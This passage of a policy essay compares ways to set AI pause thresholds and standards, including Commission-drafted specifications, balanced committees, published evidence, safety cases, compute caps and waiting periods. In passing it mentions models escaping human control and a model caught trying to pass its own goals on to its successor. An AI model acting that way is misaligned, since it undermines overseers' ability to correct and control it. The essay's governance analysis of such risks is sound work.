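Karen Yeung, who studies law and ethics at the University of Birmingham, and the consultant Patricia Shaw want the European Commission to take charge of drafting politically contested standards. The university's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their "twin track" plan. CEN, CENELEC and their telecoms counterpart, ETSI, would keep the standards that mainly help products work together or provide minimum health and safety protection. The Commission would preside over the rest, which cover products whose makers' interests conflict directly with other people's or subjects that attract serious political debate, and issue them as common specifications.

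Under the AI Act, the Commission can write common specifications only when the standards organisations have failed to deliver. Yeung and Shaw propose making them the normal route for contested subjects. The Commission would then set the measure, test procedure and cut-off for a pause threshold, instead of a committee where companies hold many of the seats. CAISI could do this in the United States, and the AI Security Institute in Britain.

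It is unclear which track a pause threshold would fall under. A limit on help with biological weapons is a health and safety measure, which suggests the first track, but a halt also sets a company's interests directly against the public's, which suggests the second. Yeung and Shaw say someone still has to work out the criteria for choosing a track. Because those criteria would determine who writes the threshold, developers would have a strong reason to lobby over them.

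Some evidence suggests that public bodies write stricter rules than industry does. The American government's limits on working hours at nuclear plants were tighter than the oil industry's own limits for its refineries. But the experts the Commission appointed to write its code of practice still let each company decide how much risk was acceptable. Public bodies can set a number without asking the companies, but they may not want to.

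The main objection is that public bodies lack the staff, access and speed for this work. Some started with far less money than others. Britain gave the forerunner of its institute an initial £100 million in 2023, while Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the American institute that became CAISI. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that the government shifted CAISI's focus towards standards and innovation in 2025, and that it has no mandate to make companies report AI incidents. CAISI concentrates its evaluations on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks, so a biological threshold would fit its remit better than one for automated AI research.

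National institutes also often get less access to a model than its developer's own testers. Mehta proposes weighting testing hours by level of access and suggests, as a placeholder, that an hour through the ordinary public interface should count as one-fifth of an hour with full access to the model's internals. A government team that spent 1,000 hours testing a model through the public interface would get credit for 200. If such a team wrote the standard, it might specify a test that requires only public access because it had never been able to try a better one.

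The objection about speed is weaker. The EU's code was a little over two months late. JTC 21 missed its deadline by far more, and the oil industry took almost 14 years to produce an acceptable standard on fatigue. Researchers at Britain's institute have measured how much a larger computing budget raises a model's scores, which shows that a public body can do advanced work.

Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments lack the technical means to regulate AI in detail, and that leaving it to industry standards lets unaccountable people make choices about values. To avoid both problems, they propose that a government set the outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The government would audit the regulators and could compare their results with the required outcome.

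Clark works at Anthropic, so the proposal comes partly from a company it might regulate, but under it developers would no longer set the cut-off. The audit would be difficult because nobody can count the catastrophes that a good regulator prevented. Hadfield and Clark suggest measuring outcomes that a government can count, such as the frequency of fraudulent transactions. Developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient licensed regulator.

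*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that competing private bodies certify developers that volunteer to take part. Those developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but the legal protection would weaken one of the few incentives a developer has to prefer a strict test.

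### Balanced committees and paid seats

American standards bodies already have rules to stop one side from dominating. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits these bodies under its *Essential Requirements*. Its usual test of balance is that no interest group should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes a safety standard, or a majority on any other committee. Under Circular A-119, a White House instruction, federal agencies should prefer standards from bodies with open participation, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and decisions by consensus.

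Companies made up 38% of the JTC 21 members on a list that Corporate Europe Observatory compiled, which is above ANSI's limit for safety standards but below its general limit. Companies and consultancies together made up 55%, which is above both limits. A committee could therefore pass or fail ANSI's test depending on whether it counts consultants as industry and whether it considers its subject a matter of safety.

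ANSI's balance requirement can be weak. ANSI approved the refinery fatigue standard even though industry held roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of the votes. A standards body that lacks balance can generally meet the requirement by making a real effort to recruit members from other groups, as API did with advertisements and direct approaches. A firmer rule would forbid the committee to vote until those groups' seats were filled.

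The effect of even a strict limit on developer seats depends on the committee's voting rule. Suppose a committee of 30 needs 20 votes to adopt a cut-off. If developers hold ten seats, the other 20 members can adopt it without them only if they all agree. Developers can then block it by persuading one of those 20, perhaps a consultant or an academic with a company grant.

Public-interest members can't do much if nobody pays for their time. The EU helps fund trade unions and consumer groups but gives them no vote on the standards. Of these cases, the stricter second edition of the fatigue standard is the best evidence for balanced membership, though public criticism of API may also have helped make it stricter.

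Open drafts make developers' influence easier to trace, provided that each change carries the name and employer of whoever proposed it, but they leave developers with all the choices they had before. Publishing drafts may also lead participants to bargain less frankly and move the real discussion to private calls.

The larger weakness of committee rules is that they cover only voting. Chemical companies influenced workplace exposure limits without having a vote, and a perfectly balanced AI committee could still depend on developers for information.

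### Evidence that outsiders can check

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gives three reasons. Competitors could learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is socially and legally difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies could join the debate about standards, and would probably accept less risk because they gain less from fast progress. Outsiders could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

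Publishing the details of a test would give developers less control over who judges its result. A regulator that had every participant's scores and instructions could reject a company's interpretation of an uplift trial, but it could do little if it had only the company's statement that the rise in scores was "not significant".

One outside review has already shown how reviewers can check a developer's claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR could make these criticisms only because it had seen how Anthropic reached its conclusion.

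Cotra also warns against expecting too much from audits yet, because companies' claims about loss of control (humans no longer being able to stop or correct an AI) are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or refute. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test with a budget of 10 million tokens, but not whether its model is "adequately controlled" until somebody defines that phrase. Cotra therefore wants investigators to produce much more evidence before governments build a system around verifying claims.

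The strongest objection is that the most useful evidence is often the hardest to release, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is why a second opinion on it would be valuable.

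Some secrecy is reasonable. Full notes from a biological trial might help an attacker, and details of a training method might help a less careful rival. Even METR's report on the Hugging Face breach left out the prompts and code its investigators had used. A second, independent team could review the unredacted material and be free to publish any disagreement with the first. A developer would then have to win over two teams, though this would cost more and the public would still have to trust the reviewers.

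### Making developers prove safety

A standard can also specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If the developer must prove that its model is safe, a weak test no longer helps the developer. In the hypothetical trial with 75 people per group, this rule would be the least expensive change to make, and it cut the share of dangerous models that passed from about 75% to about 3%.

Safety cases apply this principle to all of a company's evidence. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, describes the usual version. Before deploying a model, a company must argue convincingly that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company must halt development until it has answered their objections.

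Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on loose judgement while companies and investors pressed them to let development continue. Westover thinks companies would probably carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Because no one can specify exactly what a good safety case contains, auditors might also favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

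The other main objection would hold even if auditors were never wrong. Westover imagines a magic box that correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. A company could still develop methods that a foreign government steals and uses, without deploying any model that would fail this test. A halt might also come too late, as when a driver first tests the brakes at the edge of a cliff. And rivals would find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows it is serious.

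Westover's prediction about auditors is plausible but not inevitable. If auditors applied the burden of proof strictly and nobody could make a convincing safety case, they would stop every sufficiently dangerous model, which would amount to a pause. Westover lists excessive delay as a smaller worry about safety cases. The dispute therefore depends largely on who the auditors are and whether they could refuse a powerful company. Earlier experience doesn't settle it. INPO's inspectors grade their own industry harshly, but closing the Peach Bottom plant took a government order.

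Westover still wants risk assessment to inform the pace of development, and colleagues have made a stronger case for it. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* called a legal limit on risk its best guess at the ideal system, provided that governments had time to prepare. Under this system, several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how dangerous each company's work would be over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep it below a maximum.

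Unlike a flat limit on computing, a limit on risk would reward a developer for a safer but less efficient design. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the best response would be to withdraw that model, and slowing all research by the same amount would be worse. The AI Futures Project also wants to save most of the delay for very capable models, when extra time would help most, but a fixed limit on computing slows progress mainly at lower levels of capability.

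Its example of a limit is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk independently for a year, the combined chance would be about 30%. The group calls the 1% limit enormously high and bases it on what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. The old limits on workplace chemicals had a similar weakness, since the committee that set them seems to have chosen levels that industry could reach.

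Averaging the assessors' estimates also leaves room for influence. If three assessors estimate the monthly risk at 0.5%, 1% and 3%, the simple average is 1.5% and the company must cut its risk. If the government drops the third assessor as an outlier, the average falls to 0.75% and the company passes. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure the assessors, and warns that a poor version of this system could displace rules that are harder to game.

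A halt rule could use risk assessments without letting a favourable one exempt a company from its other requirements. For instance, the rule could set a fixed computing limit for every developer, and an assessment could add restrictions but never remove that limit. This would be somewhat like the output floor for banks. A lenient auditor could still fail to stop a dangerous model, but couldn't speed up work on its successor.

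### Limits on computing

A rule can limit what goes into making a model instead of measuring how dangerous the model is. In 2024, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* described the advantages of using training computation as a trigger: it is objective, developers can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. It also doesn't require anyone to decide how many novices to recruit for a test or how long to coach them.

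The count of training computation has since become a worse guide to ability. Epoch AI, a research group, wrote with policy writers from Google DeepMind that pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90–99% of training computation when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now gain much more from later stages. Ball also points out that many thresholds did not cover the first reasoning models, which improved mainly through reinforcement learning after pre-training.

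Recent proposals would limit computing for research across a whole company. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want each developer to log every job on its machines, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals, and a cap would limit the share of computing used to make models more capable. Dean and Larsen illustrate the effect with an example company.

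| Use of computing | Without a cap | With a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable, including customer data used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cap doesn't depend on capability tests or risk estimates, so a developer can't delay a halt by testing its model weakly. But under this plan the company is the first to sort the jobs, using AI and its own staff. Dean and Larsen concede that a "crisp definition" of capabilities research is hard to give. For example, an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could improve both its safety and its usefulness. If the company in the table filed such experiments under "other research" and they used 10% of its computing, the real share for capabilities would be 30%, or 1.5 times the cap.

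In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) expect companies to reframe their work in this way. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless research as capabilities work than miss research that speeds up AI. They reject the safest definition, which would count everything a developer does, because companies could then use none of their remaining computing for safety research or customers.

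To address part of the problem, the AI Futures Project would require a company to spend a minimum share of its computing on safety research and publish the results, along with nearly all the code. An auditor would then mostly check whether the company had published the work, which is easier than deciding whether it was really about safety. If a company used this share to improve its models, its rivals could copy the research. The group would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on improving their models. Requiring too much openness could make the research less relevant, because companies might leave their secret production methods out of it.

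Auditors also have to find all of a company's computers. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on AI research fails if a company can do forbidden work on machines the auditors don't monitor. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that error is a share of all the company's computing, a company with a 20% cap could reach 26%.

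No government has tried such a cap, so the evidence for its effect comes from models of AI progress. Larsen and Dean estimate in the blog version of their proposal (2026) that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident about any detail of their plan.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) accepts that limits on inputs are easy to measure and agree on but thinks they are fairly easy to game. Leicht would combine them with safety requirements and a limit on how much progress is allowed at a time. The combination would be harder for a developer to game, because relabelling its research wouldn't help it pass a safety test.

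### Waiting periods and what counts as a stronger model

Waiting periods limit another input, the help that AI gives researchers. They don't require anyone to decide whether a model is dangerous, but under Amodei's version someone must still define "significantly greater capabilities".

The choice of measure can determine whether a rule delays a model's use in research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. A rule based on loss would count o3 as no stronger than GPT-4o and let researchers use it immediately, while a rule based on the index would probably delay its use.

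Developers are proposing the measures as well. OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits relies partly on perplexity, which is another way of expressing this loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, presenting the company's own loss curve and describing the measure's drawbacks. Loss doesn't capture what a model learns through reinforcement learning, so limiting it would encourage companies to rely more on that stage. Kaplan's warning is an example of developers' knowledge making a rule stricter, and an outsider might well have missed the problem.

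A rule must also specify which earlier model a new one is compared with. Suppose a rule counts a gain of ten points on the index as significant, and each month a company finishes a model that scores four points higher than its last. If the rule compares each model with its predecessor, no model ever triggers a waiting period. If it compares each model with the last one that went through a waiting period, the third new model is 12 points higher and triggers another.

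The AI Futures Project suggests avoiding this definition by allowing AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. An age limit is much easier to check. But Ball notes that companies update their models almost weekly, so a standard would have to specify whether a small update restarts the nine-month period. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as helping with AI research.

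A short wait has a modest effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. These figures all depend on one group's model, so they don't independently confirm each other. They suggest that the definition of a "halt" matters as much as the trigger, since a company could stop the visible training run and continue most of the work behind it.

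In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period does more later. Companies would then have more definitions to dispute, but they would need to win several of those disputes to avoid any slowdown.

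### Separating data from votes

All of these proposals need developers' help. Ball lists seven safeguards for which only a frontier developer could take main responsibility, including checking training data for security weaknesses and giving governments a model to test before release. Developers' engineers also know which prompts and tools bring out a model's abilities, and can explain why a test that looks sensible gives a false result. A standard written without them would probably be easier to evade, because its writers would know less about how models work.

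But this expertise can't settle how much risk the public should accept. An engineer can say that ten times the computing budget raises a model's score by 12 points. People who answer to the public should decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping an attacker is too high. The Frontier Model Forum has said much the same.

A pause rule could therefore require developers to supply data and technical advice but give them no vote on the threshold. Mehta proposes something similar for groups that would respond to reports of dangerous AI. These groups would include government evaluators, outside experts, and company engineers who serve in rotation and must withdraw from certain decisions. For a pause threshold, withdrawing only from discussions of their own employer's model wouldn't be enough, because a lenient threshold would benefit every developer.

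Taking away developers' votes is not enough to limit their influence. Company consultants on the workplace chemicals committee had no vote, but they controlled much of what the voting members read. To avoid this, developers would have to hand over their full results, including failed and abandoned tests, and a public employee would have to write the summary. Developers could respond to the summary in writing, and the committee would publish their response.

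Companies might supply less data if they lost their votes, since they share much of it voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic chose those measures and could stop publishing them. A legal duty to provide data, like the one FINRA can enforce against brokers, would remove the bargaining power companies get from being free to withhold it. Government would still need staff with enough technical skill to notice missing data, so developers' advantage in expertise would shrink only as public bodies hired people who had done the same work.
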